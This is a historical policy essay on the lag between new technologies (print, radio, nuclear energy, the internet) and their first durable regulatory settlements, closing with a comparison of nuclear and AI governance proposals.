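The 25-year cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but over that period government usually changes hands several times and most of the people who drafted a law retire, so a rule that survives no longer depends on its sponsors. Under a ten-year test, the steamboat inspections of 1838 would have counted as a settlement just as Burke was recording their failure. A hundred-year test would exclude federal control of railway rates, which began in 1906 and governed the industry for most of the twentieth century.

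Any threshold from 16 to 39 years would sort these cases in the same way. Among the settlements that fail, Wisconsin's rate law lasted two years, the 1838 inspection system 14 years for passenger steamers, and Britain's first Railway Commission 15. The shortest-lived settlement that passes, the British rule on cheap trains, lasted 39 years. The choice of threshold can matter in other cases. Britain's Central Electricity Board, created in 1926, gave way to a nationalised industry in 1948, so as a governing body it would pass a 20-year test and fail a 25-year one. Giving the actual lifespan along with the verdict lets readers apply a different threshold.

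Deciding what counts as the core of a law is harder. The Act of 1838 was not formally repealed until 1871, and Congress carried its manslaughter clause into the new law almost unchanged. Anyone who treats that clause as the core could call the 1838 Act durable and put the lag at 31 years. Inspection is the better choice because it was how the Act was supposed to prevent explosions, whereas prosecutors rarely used the penalties. The test also does not measure quality. The Interstate Commerce Commission had lasted ten years when the Supreme Court confirmed that it could not set rates, and it would have passed the test at 25 years even if Congress had never given it that power.

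The test's main drawback is that it excludes recent laws. As of December 2026, no law adopted after 2001 can pass, however well it works, and a law from 2002 cannot pass until 2027. Technologies whose main rules were adopted after 2001 can be compared fairly with steamboats and railways only on the time to the first response or to working enforcement.

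## Settlements that failed and were replaced: print and radio

By 1600 a London guild had controlled English printing for more than 40 years, long enough to pass the 25-year test. It lost that control in 1695, and in 1710 Parliament passed a copyright act with very different rules. The familiar figure of 260 years for print runs from about 1450 to the 1710 act. The lag is 107 years if the guild's charter of 1557 counts as the settlement, and 436 if a settlement must also cover copying across borders, which had no general treaty until the Berne Convention of 1886.

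Radio in the United States followed a similar course much faster. Congress passed a general law in 1912, the courts found in the 1920s that it gave the government almost no control over frequencies, and Congress replaced the law in 1927.

### Privileges and censorship before 1557

Printers in Mainz were experimenting with metal type by the late 1440s, so 1450 is an approximate date. In September 1469 Venice granted Johannes of Speyer, an immigrant from Mainz, the sole right to print anything in its territory for five years. This is the first known privilege that a European government gave a printer (Kostylo 2008, *Commentary on Johannes of Speyer's monopoly 1469*). He died within months, and the government let the monopoly lapse. It granted no more privileges for 17 years, and at least fifty printers worked in the city between 1469 and 1480.

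Competition then created a demand for rules. A Venetian Bible of 1478, in 930 copies, cost 450 to 500 ducats in paper and labour, when a typesetter might earn 50 or 60 ducats a year. The printer paid this before selling any copies, and a rival could print the same text. Many presses failed after one or two editions, so printers began asking for privileges, which gave them the sole right to print particular titles. In 1486 the historian Marcantonio Sabellico received what Kostylo, in *Commentary on Marcantonio Sabellico's privilege (1486)* (2008), identifies as the first recorded privilege for an author. By 1526 printers and authors had obtained at least 254. Venice's first general law on the trade came in 1517. According to Kostylo's *Commentary on the Venetian Senate's first Decree on Press Affairs* (2008), it cancelled all existing privileges and allowed new ones only for new works.

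The Archbishop of Mainz's edict of 22 March 1485 is a better candidate for the first response to print than the grant of 1469, which was a privilege for one person rather than a general rule. Kawohl's *Commentary on Privilege of the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg* describes the edict, which covered a large part of Germany. It forbade anyone to translate books into German, or to sell such translations, without a censor's approval. Offenders faced excommunication, a fine and the loss of the books. The archbishop mainly feared that uneducated people would misread scripture. Counted from 1450, the first response to print took 35 years.

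Printing came later to England, where William Caxton set up the first press in 1476, according to the Stationers' Company. Goff's *Early English Newspapers and the Law* notes that a proclamation by Henry VIII in November 1538 required the Privy Council or its deputies to examine and license all books. The proclamation came 62 years after Caxton's press and 88 years after the one in Mainz.

### How the guild and the licensers worked

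The Stationers' Company was a guild of booksellers, printers and bookbinders. It had 97 members when Mary I gave it a royal charter in 1557, according to UWM Libraries' *Expiration of the Licensing Act*. From then on, only members and people with special royal permission could print for sale in England.

*Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557* (Deazley 2008) explains how the guild used this power. A member who wanted to publish a book asked the guild's wardens for a licence and entered the title in the guild's register. No other member could then print that title, and the guild's court could fine one who did. In December 1557, the guild fined Robert Caley four shillings for printing a book without a licence. The right to print a title had no time limit, and its owner could sell it or leave it to an heir. Authors were not members, so they could not hold it.

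The preamble to the charter gave another purpose, to stop seditious and heretical books. Some historians accept this and believe the guild policed the press in return for its monopoly. But the guild had been asking for a charter since 1542, and its register contains few traces of censorship. Only about 50 of some 1,600 entries between 1557 and 1571 mention a licence from outside the guild, nearly always from a bishop or archbishop. The Protestant Elizabeth I confirmed the charter without removing its reference to Catholic doctrine. She and her parliaments dealt with dangerous books mainly through proclamations and treason laws. Deazley therefore favours the view that the charter was mostly a business arrangement.

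The state became more involved later. By the 1580s, 42 per cent of the entries recorded approval from the church authorities. In 1586 the Star Chamber, a royal court, banned any book that broke the guild's ordinances, as Deazley (2008) reports in *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586*. Parliament abolished the court in 1641 but restored licensing under its own authority in 1643. When Charles II returned in 1660, Parliament's wartime ordinances lost their force because no king had agreed to them.

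The Licensing Act of 1662, which Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008) examines, filled the gap. Nobody could publish a book without a licence from an official, and the book's subject determined which official. The Act also confirmed the rights in the guild's register, so publishing an unlicensed book and pirating one were offences under the same statute. The guild's officers could still search for illegal printing, and royal messengers now could too.

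Roger L'Estrange, who supervised the press for the king from 1663, thought it absurd to rely on the guild. Its members sold many of the forbidden books, and he complained that they were supposed "to Prosecute their own Agents, and to Punish Themselves". American steamboat inspectors had a similar conflict of interest before 1852, when their fees came from the owners whose boats they inspected.

Parliament first passed the Act for two years and then renewed it. It was in force from 1662 to 1679 and from 1685 to 1695, so it fails the test because neither period reached 25 years. The guild's monopoly passes because it lasted 138 years, with interruptions.

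### Why licensing ended

The philosopher John Locke began complaining about the Act in 1693. He defended the liberty to print, but he was angrier with the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers", which held the rights to the ancient Latin authors and sold bad editions at high prices. He thought it ridiculous that anyone could own the work of writers who had died before printing existed. For living authors, he suggested the right might end 50 or 70 years after the author's death or the book's first printing.

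In February 1695 the Commons refused without a vote to renew the Act, but the Lords put it back into the bill. Edward Clarke, a member of the Commons and a friend of Locke, then took the Commons' reasons for refusing to the Lords, who gave way in April. The Commons argued that the Act had failed in its purpose, that the ordinary courts could punish seditious writers, and that the guild had abused its monopoly. As Deazley points out, little of this concerned free speech. The Commons also denied that the Lords could originate a bill containing fines.

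The Act expired in May 1695, and printers soon opened shops in towns such as Birmingham and Chester. Later attempts to restore licensing failed, and Kazan (2023) notes in *Forces Behind the Demise of the Licensing Act* that it never came back. 1695 is therefore a better end date than 1710 for the question of who may decide what people print, even though nobody in Parliament set out to create a free press. That makes the lag 245 years counting from Mainz, or 219 counting from Caxton.

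### The Statute of Anne and the Berne Convention

The end of licensing also left the guild's register without statutory backing. Leading booksellers petitioned Parliament in December 1709, complaining that others were reprinting their books. According to Deazley's *Commentary on the Statute of Anne 1710* (2008), the first draft of their bill described a book as the author's "undoubted Property", which the author could sell to a bookseller, and set no time limit. The Commons removed that description and added limits.

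Under the final Act, the owner of a new book had the sole right to print it for 14 years. The right then returned to the author for another 14 years if the author was still alive. Books already in print received a single term of 21 years. Anyone could own these rights, including authors, so they were no longer limited to the guild's members. The Commons also tried to protect people whose books the guild's clerk refused to register, but drafted the clause so badly that, read literally, it gave the right to the clerk.

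The Act was durable, lasting until 1842, but the London booksellers did not accept its time limits for decades. In 1739 the Tonson family won an injunction against a Scottish printer over Milton's *Paradise Lost*, eight years after their 21-year term had run out. They and other booksellers argued that authors had a permanent right under the common law, and that the statute only added penalties for a limited time. A court agreed in 1769, but the House of Lords rejected the argument in 1774. Since a settlement requires the main parties to accept which law governs their disputes, 1774 may be a better date than 1710, and would make the lag 324 years.

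The Act applied only in Great Britain, so a printer in another country could still reprint a British book freely. Under the Berne Convention of 1886, each member state agreed to give authors from other member states the same protection as its own. Ten states signed at first, and the United States did not join until 1989.

| Order | Years from Mainz (1450) | Years from Caxton (1476) | How long it lasted |
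|---|---|---|---|
| Stationers' charter (1557) | 107 | 81 | 138 years as a monopoly, with interruptions |
| End of licensing (1695) | 245 | 219 | Licensing never returned |
| Statute of Anne (1710) | 260 | 234 | 132 years |
| Berne Convention (1886) | 436 | 410 | Still in force, with revisions |

The 260-year figure measures from an event in one country to an event in another. Counting from Caxton's press instead shortens it by 26 years, even though Parliament acted no faster.

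### Whether 1710 is a modern choice

Historians of copyright have their own reasons to distrust the date. *The History of Copyright History*, by Kretschmer, Bently and Deazley, describes a story that spread in the nineteenth century, in which the law rises from primitive privileges to the full recognition of authors. In 1854, for example, the Swiss jurist Johann Kaspar Bluntschli set out four stages: privileges, publishers' rights, literary property and the author's personal right, which he considered the most perfect. In this story, the guild's 138 years are a delay before the real settlement. This view is hard to avoid. When Bently and Kretschmer applied for funding to build an archive of copyright documents, they listed almost the same milestones as the table above, and they later admitted that the project had taken them as given.

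The objection succeeds against anyone who picks 1710 because authors won their rights that year. The Commons deleted the strongest statement of those rights. In *The Statute of Anne*, Bracha describes the Act as a compromise between the guild's interests, fear of its monopoly, concern for authors and the wish to encourage learning, and says booksellers had brought up authors and learning mainly to help their own case. American states copied the Act in the 1780s and Congress did so in 1790, and for more than a century American writers reinterpreted it to suit whatever reform they wanted. Historians still disagree about its purpose. Lyman Ray Patterson saw it as a law against monopoly, John Feather thought it mostly served the booksellers, and Deazley thinks Parliament chiefly wanted more useful books.

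A better argument for dating the settlement to 1710 is that the Act replaced a private guild's rules with a public law open to everyone. That was a large change, whatever one thinks of authors. But it shows only that the second order differed from the first, and the guild had already decided who could print what for more than a century.

The familiar series also treats print differently from railways. The count for railways ends in 1887 with the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress later abolished. The count for print skips a settlement that lasted longer than the Commission and ends with the one that replaced it. If both counts stop at the first durable settlement, the lag is 107 years for print and 57 for railways. Counting to the replacement instead adds 153 years to the lag for print.

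Measuring every lag to the latest settlement would be consistent, but it would bias the comparison. Print has had more than five centuries for settlements to fail and be replaced, while the public internet has had about three decades. Older technologies would therefore tend to show longer lags even if societies had always made their first lasting rules at the same speed. The first durable settlement is a fairer end date, and the date of any replacement is worth giving beside it.

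### Radio before broadcasting

Guglielmo Marconi applied for a British patent on wireless telegraphy in June 1896, and in 1900 his company began selling a regular service to ships. It told its operators not to exchange messages with ships that used rivals' equipment, except in emergencies. Germany, whose manufacturers competed with Marconi's company, called a conference of nine governments in Berlin in 1903. Britain and Italy, which had ties to the company, would not fully accept the result. A second Berlin conference in 1906 produced a convention that required coast stations and ships to exchange messages regardless of whose equipment they used, and set standard wavelengths for ships.

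Britain's Wireless Telegraphy Act of 1904 required anyone operating a wireless station to have a licence from the Postmaster General. Parliament passed it as a temporary measure but kept renewing it, and replaced it only in 1949. The US Radio Act, passed in August 1912, four months after the *Titanic* sank, required operators to have a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor.

Both laws had to deal with interference. A receiver cannot separate two signals on the same frequency, so a listener within range of both hears a jumble. Slightly different frequencies can be just as bad. Stations transmitting at 700,000 and 701,000 cycles per second, for example, produce a steady whistle in the receiver at the difference, 1,000 cycles per second. A signal can spoil reception of other stations far beyond the area where people can follow its programmes, especially at night, when the upper atmosphere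 reflects medium-wave signals back to the ground hundreds of miles away.

### How the American law failed

Regular broadcasting to the American public began in 1920. Congress had written the Radio Act of 1912 for messages between stations, but *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) says the Commerce Department also used it to license broadcasters. Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce from 1921, at first put almost all broadcasters on a single wavelength, so stations in the same city had to take turns.

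In 1923 a federal court held that Hoover could not refuse a licence to a qualified applicant. In April 1926 another court ruled that he could not assign a station its wavelength or hours. Hoover did not appeal and stopped trying to control frequencies. Almost 200 new stations went on the air between July 1926 and February 1927, and others raised their power or moved to frequencies already in use. More than 700 stations soon shared about 90 channels.

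The broadcasters themselves suffered from this. A station might win listeners by moving onto a rival's frequency, but if every station did so, nobody could hear anything, and people would stop buying radios. The larger stations therefore wanted a regulator, unlike the railway companies that fought rate laws. An agreement among existing stations could not solve the problem without some way to bind outsiders, because a new station had good reason to take a popular frequency. Track gauge is a closer comparison than rate laws, but a new railway had every reason to adopt the gauge that most others had agreed on.

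In November 1926, an Illinois court ruled on a complaint by the *Chicago Tribune*'s station that another station, Oak Leaves, had moved too close to its frequency. The judge treated the older station's long use of the frequency as something like a property right and ordered Oak Leaves to stay at least 50,000 cycles per second away.

Congress instead passed a resolution against private claims to wavelengths, and on 23 February 1927 the president signed the Radio Act. The Act created a Federal Radio Commission to grant temporary licences where this served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". In 1934 Congress transferred the commission's work to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which also regulated telephones and telegraphs but kept the same licensing standard. The first commission lasted only seven years, but the core rule, that a federal body assigns frequencies and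 nobody owns them, easily passes the 25-year test, so the durable settlement dates from 1927.

The 1912 Act also required a federal licence, but after the rulings the licence was little more than a registration. Dating the durable rule to 1912, which would make the lag 16 years, is therefore unpersuasive.

### Coase's argument for property rights

In *The Federal Communications Commission*, the economist Ronald Coase (1959) argued that Congress had made a mistake. Officials had long said that the government must allocate frequencies because there were too few for everyone, but Coase replied that almost everything in an economy is scarce. Two people cannot grow wheat and park cars on the same piece of land, and the usual solution is to let someone own the land and sell it. He thought the government could define rights to frequencies in the same way and auction them.

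According to Essential Scholars (2023), he also argued that the aim should be to get the most value from the spectrum as a whole rather than to minimise interference. Suppose a taxi company would gain $500 a month from a radio service that costs a neighbouring station $300 in lost advertising. A regulator who allows no interference would refuse the service and forgo a net gain of $200. If the station owned the right to a clear signal, the taxi company could pay it $400, and both would be better off. If the taxi company owned the right to transmit, the station would not pay enough to stop it. The service goes ahead in both cases, and ownership affects only who bears the loss. This early form of the Coase theorem assumes that bargaining is cheap, which is less likely when a signal affects dozens of stations at night.

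When Coase presented the idea to the FCC in 1959, the first question was "is this all a big joke?", according to Reason's *Ronald Coase vs. the Broadcast Monopolists*. Congress did not permit auctions until 1993, and it excluded radio and television licences, as Hazlett notes in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*.

Hazlett agrees with Coase about auctions but disagrees about the history. In an earlier article, which Moss and Fein discuss, he argued that Congress knew about property rights in 1927, because the Oak Leaves ruling had just created them, and deliberately rejected them. In his account, established broadcasters gained protection from new competitors, and politicians gained influence over the broadcasters. He suspects that Hoover let the chaos grow to force Congress to act. Charlotte Twight pointed out that Congress had begun work on the law months before the ruling,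 which is a difficulty for his argument.

Moss and Fein think lawmakers were mainly afraid that a few owners would control political speech. In a 1926 debate, Representative Luther Johnson said that if a trust bought every newspaper, others could start new ones, but if it bought the limited number of radio stations, the public would be helpless. Senator James Couzens worried that a company could buy all the stations in a district and get their licences with them. An auction would not have removed this danger, just as a market in votes would not make elections fairer. The Act also banned foreign control of stations, which is hard to explain as a favour to station owners, since it reduced the number of possible buyers.

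This evidence is good, but it consists largely of speeches, and politicians seldom admit to serving an industry. In practice, the regulators favoured large commercial stations over those run for a religious or political cause. Both motives were probably present.

The dispute has little effect on the lag, because the date of the settlement is still 1927 even if Coase was right about auctions. If other courts had followed the Illinois judge, the country might have had a rule a few months earlier. But one state court could not bind the rest of the country, and radio signals cross state lines.

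### Whether broadcasting restarted the clock

The table gives the number of years from two possible starts to each law. A minus sign means that the law came first.

| Start | Britain, 1904 Act | Berlin convention (1906) | US, 1912 Act | US, 1927 Act | US, 1934 Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marconi's patent (1896) | 8 | 10 | 16 | 31 | 38 |
| Regular broadcasting (1920) | −16 | −14 | −8 | 7 | 14 |

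The case for measuring the lag from 1920 instead of 1896 is that broadcasting raised problems that ship telegraphy did not. Hundreds of stations competed for the same listeners, and control of a station brought political influence. Nobody in 1896 could have written the Act of 1927, because these problems did not yet exist. American courts also confirmed that the old law did not give the government the powers it needed to regulate broadcasting.

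Britain's experience is evidence against a restart. The Act of 1904 gave the Postmaster General wide discretion over licences, and in 1922 the Post Office used it to license a single national broadcaster, the British Broadcasting Company. Broadcasting needed no new law there, so the lag from Marconi's patent is 8 years. The two countries faced the same physical problem but differed in how much power the legislature had given the licensing official, so the American failure had as much to do with the drafting of the 1912 Act as with the novelty of broadcasting.

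Counting from the start of a new use shortens other lags as well as radio's. Large-scale trade in electricity between American states was, like broadcasting, new in about 1920, and Congress regulated it in 1935. Counted this way, electricity's lag falls from 53 years to about 15 and radio's from 31 to 7, so the gap between them shrinks from 22 years to about 8. Applying this method to radio alone would make the decline in lags look steeper than it is.

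The longer count is better for comparing whole technologies, but it should start in 1900 rather than 1896. The count for electricity starts with the first public power stations, and the nearest equivalent for radio is Marconi's commercial service of 1900. Counted from then, the American lag is 27 years. The 7-year figure measures only how quickly Congress dealt with a new use of a technology it already regulated.

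## National and international settlement: nuclear energy

The familiar figure of 19 years for nuclear energy matches the time from the discovery of fission in December 1938 to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. This count starts from a scientific discovery and ends with an international body, whereas the counts for print, railways, electricity and radio start from an invention or a first service and end with a national law. If the count for electricity also started from a scientific discovery, it would start in 1831. If the nuclear count ran from the first bomb to the first American law, it would be about one year.

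National and international lags can differ this much because a legislature can bind people who opposed a law, while a treaty binds only the states that join it, and most treaties let them leave. This hardly matters for some technologies, since high railway rates in one country do little harm in another. It mattered more for books, which crossed borders, and 176 years passed between Britain's copyright act and the Berne Convention. For radio, by contrast, the Berlin convention of 1906 came before the American law because ships of every country needed to exchange messages.

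Nuclear energy clearly shows the difference between national and international settlement. A bomb made lawfully in one country can destroy a city in another, so both populations can be in danger even if both countries have good domestic laws. A government that gives up its bombs while a rival keeps some is worse off, so each has reason to wait for the other to disarm first.

### The lags

The table shows each lag in calendar years, measured from the discovery of fission and from the first atomic bomb. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945 and used atomic bombs against Japan in August.

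| Step | Level | From fission (1938) | From the first bomb (1945) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan for international control, which failed (June 1946) | International | 8 | 1 |
| US Atomic Energy Act (August 1946) | National | 8 | 1 |
| Revised US Atomic Energy Act (1954) | National | 16 | 9 |
| IAEA (1957) | International | 19 | 12 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty signed (1968) | International | 30 | 23 |
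| Non-Proliferation Treaty in force (1970) | International | 32 | 25 |
| Separate US safety regulator (1975) | National | 37 | 30 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty extended indefinitely (1995) | International | 57 | 50 |

The bomb is the better starting point for measuring the lag, for the same reason that 1882 was better than 1831 for electricity. But governments made rules well before 1945. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Germany was banning uranium exports by April 1939, four months after the first sign of fission. Taken literally, the ban is the first response, but the ministry responsible was also holding a secret meeting on military uses that month, so the ban looks more like an early move in an arms race than an attempt to govern the technology.

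Nuclear power started later, in June 1954, when a Soviet plant first sent nuclear electricity to a public grid. Counted from then, the lag is two months to Congress passing the revised Act, three years to the IAEA and 21 years to the separate American regulator.

### Why the first American law came quickly

The Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the army's bomb project at the start of 1947. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the Act made whole categories of nuclear information "born secret", or classified unless officials reviewed and released them. It also gave the government a monopoly on fissionable materials, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, which kept private companies out of nuclear power.

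Congress could act within a year largely because the state already owned the technology. The army had brought the wartime research together in the Manhattan Project in 1942, and the main question in 1946 was whether soldiers or civilians should run the program. No company had a nuclear business to lose, whereas railway companies had fought rate laws in court for decades.

Secrecy also helped, because hardly anyone outside the project could form an opinion on the subject before August 1945. So did the small number of possible entrants. Building a bomb required uranium and huge plants such as those at Oak Ridge and Hanford, whereas a printer needed a press and a room. Control of the materials therefore gave control of the technology.

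The quick passage of the 1946 Act is therefore weak evidence that societies had become better at governing new technology. It shows that a government can quickly make rules for something it owns. Those rules did not suit the technology for long, and within eight years Congress rewrote the Act so that private companies could build and run reactors under licence and the United States could share more information with its allies.

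As with steamboats, whether the 1946 settlement was durable depends on what counts as its core. The Atomic Energy Commission lasted 28 years, long enough to pass the 25-year test, but the ban on private reactors lasted only eight. For weapons and their materials, 1946 is a reasonable end date, but for power stations 1954 is better, because from then on the Commission's job was to license an industry that the first Act had ruled out.

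The Commission also had to promote nuclear power while judging whether it was safe, a conflict of interest like that of the early steamboat inspectors. In 1974 Congress voted to split the Commission, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety in January 1975 and still regulates it. The American lag is therefore 1 year for control of materials, 9 years for private power and 30 years for independent safety regulation.

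### The plan that failed

In June 1946, the same summer that Congress settled domestic control of nuclear energy, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control to the United Nations. Under the plan, as summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), states would surrender the technology to an international organisation that controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. Baruch also wanted to punish violators without letting any great power veto the penalty. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first.

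The Soviet Union refused, and in 1949 it tested its own bomb. Historians do not agree on a single cause. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues give more weight to a Soviet belief that the plan would make American dominance permanent.

The domestic settlement may have made the international one harder. *Issues in Science and Technology* reports that the American secrecy rules strained relations, particularly with Britain, and did not stop the Soviet bomb, which espionage had helped. Secrecy had backfired before. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on fission, and some journals agreed to withhold papers. Soviet physicists noticed that fission papers were missing from the *Physical Review*, took this as confirmation that the danger was real, and pressed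 Moscow harder to pay attention.

### What the Agency and the Treaty settled

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, and the agency began work in 1957. It promotes nuclear technology for uses such as power and medicine. It also runs safeguards, a system of records, seals, cameras and inspections meant to detect whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons. At first, safeguards covered only what a state had agreed to submit, often as a condition of buying a reactor or fuel.

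This was much less ambitious than Baruch's plan. Creating the Agency settled who would inspect, but its founding statute did not forbid any state to build a bomb, and France and China tested one within seven years. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, adds that besides limiting the spread of weapons, Eisenhower wanted to make nuclear technology acceptable despite its risks, draw attention away from its military side and shape the new world order.

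The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. In return, members may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The Treaty set no deadline for those negotiations. India, Israel and Pakistan built bombs without ever joining, while North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The line between peaceful and military work is also unclear, because the machines that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it enough for a bomb. According to Röhrlich, most proliferation crises have been disputes about where that line falls. States adopted the measures they could agree on, even where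 stricter ones were conceivable.

The Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, so the shock of the bombing does not easily explain it, and Röhrlich considers that explanation too simple. Several founders of the nuclear order thought they could not stop the weapons from spreading. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the number of nuclear states small. If they are right, much of the lag was the time the Soviet Union took to become a nuclear equal. More energetic diplomacy in the 1950s might have shortened the wait a little, but it could not have created the common interest that the two superpowers lacked.

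The Treaty's original text called for a conference 25 years after entry into force to decide whether the Treaty should continue, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. That decision confirmed a settlement that still dates from 1968 or 1970.

### The settlement in 2026

Members review the Treaty roughly every five years. In May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), delegates from 130 states spent four weeks in New York without agreeing on a final document. It was the third failure in a row, after 2015 and 2022. The United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian facilities under safeguards. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, had warned beforehand that the Treaty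 might lose its credibility if the conference failed again.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional issue caused the deadlock each time, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. The failures therefore look less like a rejection of the Treaty. Members still expressed general support for it in New York, and its obligations do not depend on a final document. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, is less reassuring, finding divisions on disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use, which together make up the Treaty's whole bargain.

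The dispute with Iran is the more serious test. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, because Iran had not cooperated with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) reports a vote of 23 to three, with eight abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and either can veto a penalty in the Council. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that Iranian members of parliament debated leaving the Treaty in November.

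The Treaty has been in force for 56 years, so it passes the 25-year test of durability. It also still meets the broader definition of a settlement, because the parties appeal to its rules in their dispute. The United States accuses Iran of breaking the rules, and Iran complains of attacks on sites that the rules placed under inspection. An Iranian exit would weaken the case that the Treaty is a settlement, especially if neighbours followed, although the Treaty survived North Korea's exit. The attacks also give other governments a reason to doubt that accepting inspections makes them safer.

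The great powers, however, have never reached a durable settlement on the size of their arsenals. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons (mainly long-range missiles and bombers), expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Russia had offered to keep to the limits informally for another year and that the United States never formally replied. Russia said afterwards that it would observe the limits as long as the United States did.

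The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes the period since New START expired as the first since 1972 without a treaty cap on strategic weapons. Treaty coverage was not continuous before then, however, because the 1972 agreement expired in 1977 and both governments then kept to it voluntarily for some years. New START and the first START treaty each lasted 15 years, so neither meets the test for a lasting cap. Two narrower treaties, on missile defences and medium-range missiles, each lasted about 30 years before the United States withdrew. Strategic arsenals still have no lasting cap, so the lag is right-censored, meaning that it is unfinished and known only to exceed 81 years.

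A replacement is unlikely soon. China has never joined such an agreement, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative cites an American estimate that China's stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020, to a little over 600 warheads. The United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, so China has little reason to accept a cap first. The presidents of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that it set no timetable.

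### The nuclear comparison for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating AI. Hatz searched academic databases and the web and found 43 works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or institutions to give advice about AI.

Some writers on AI study the years before and just after the bomb. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, notes that Soviet spies got past even the security of Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory. He concludes that rival AI teams would stay close behind a leader, so a leader that put off safety research until the end would have little time for it. Others adapt nuclear strategy to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that rival powers could deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to attack AI infrastructure.

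A popular proposal for an international agreement would control advanced computer chips the way safeguards control uranium and plutonium. Chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain, so they are easier to track than software. Sastry and colleagues develop the idea but note that chips give off no radiation, which makes them harder to detect, and that once somebody releases a trained AI model, others can use it without repeating the training. Baker is more hopeful and argues that, with enough preparation, inspectors could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control has already handled.

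Studies of domestic AI regulation draw on reactor safety rules. One proposal would require developers to show that certain risks stay below a limit fixed in advance. Hatz calls these studies quite optimistic, while most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress how poorly the model fits. The nuclear record shows a similar divide, with domestic rules coming sooner and being easier to repair than international ones.

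Critics of comparing AI to nuclear technology point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that governments disagree about the danger. They add that AI changes faster than institutions can respond, a worry illustrated by a thought experiment that compresses nuclear history tenfold. These objections are strong reasons not to use the one-year lag of 1946 as a guide. Congress was dealing with a secret technology that the state owned, whereas companies own the leading AI systems and sell access to the public. The two technologies are more alike in how few entrants are possible, since training the most advanced AI systems takes a great many expensive chips.

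Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ. Nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence, warnings such as the Baruch Plan, and proof that governments once seriously discussed very ambitious schemes. This is persuasive up to a point, but the review was likely to find such uses because it included only works that drew explicitly on the nuclear case and made recommendations from it. That left out many people who think the comparison is a mistake. Even if the comparison is useful in these ways, a single history is not enough to forecast how long a settlement will take.

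The warning about unequal bargains is the most relevant to timing. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a broad agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like and see a benefit in restraint. With nuclear weapons, the major powers did not reach that point until the 1960s, after the Soviet Union had built its own arsenal.

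## Settlement without a clear end: the internet

The World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991, and in February 1996 the US Congress decided who is legally responsible for what people post online. The familiar five-year figure for the internet is probably the time between these two events. The claim that the lag is shrinking depends heavily on this figure because it is the lowest in the series, yet the internet is the hardest of the six technologies to assign dates to.

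### Possible starts and ends

The lag could be measured from at least four events. In October 1969 engineers in California connected the first two computers of the ARPANET, a research network funded by the US Defense Department. On 1 January 1983 the ARPANET switched to TCP/IP, the common protocols (rules for addressing and sending data) that let separate networks work as one. The web, which Tim Berners-Lee developed at the physics laboratory CERN, made the internet much easier to use from 1991. Most commercial traffic still could not use the main American backbone, which belonged to the National Science Foundation. The foundation retired it in April 1995, and private carriers took over.

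The settlement also has several possible end dates. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 limits companies' liability for what their users post. In 1998 a private body, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), began to coordinate internet addresses, and in 2016 the US government gave up its oversight of that work. The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, which restricts what organisations may do with personal data. In 2022 it adopted the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and other risks on online platforms.

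| Start | Section 230 (1996) | ICANN (1998) | End of US oversight, or GDPR (2016) | Digital Services Act (2022) | If still unsettled in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPANET (1969) | 27 | 29 | 47 | 53 | more than 57 |
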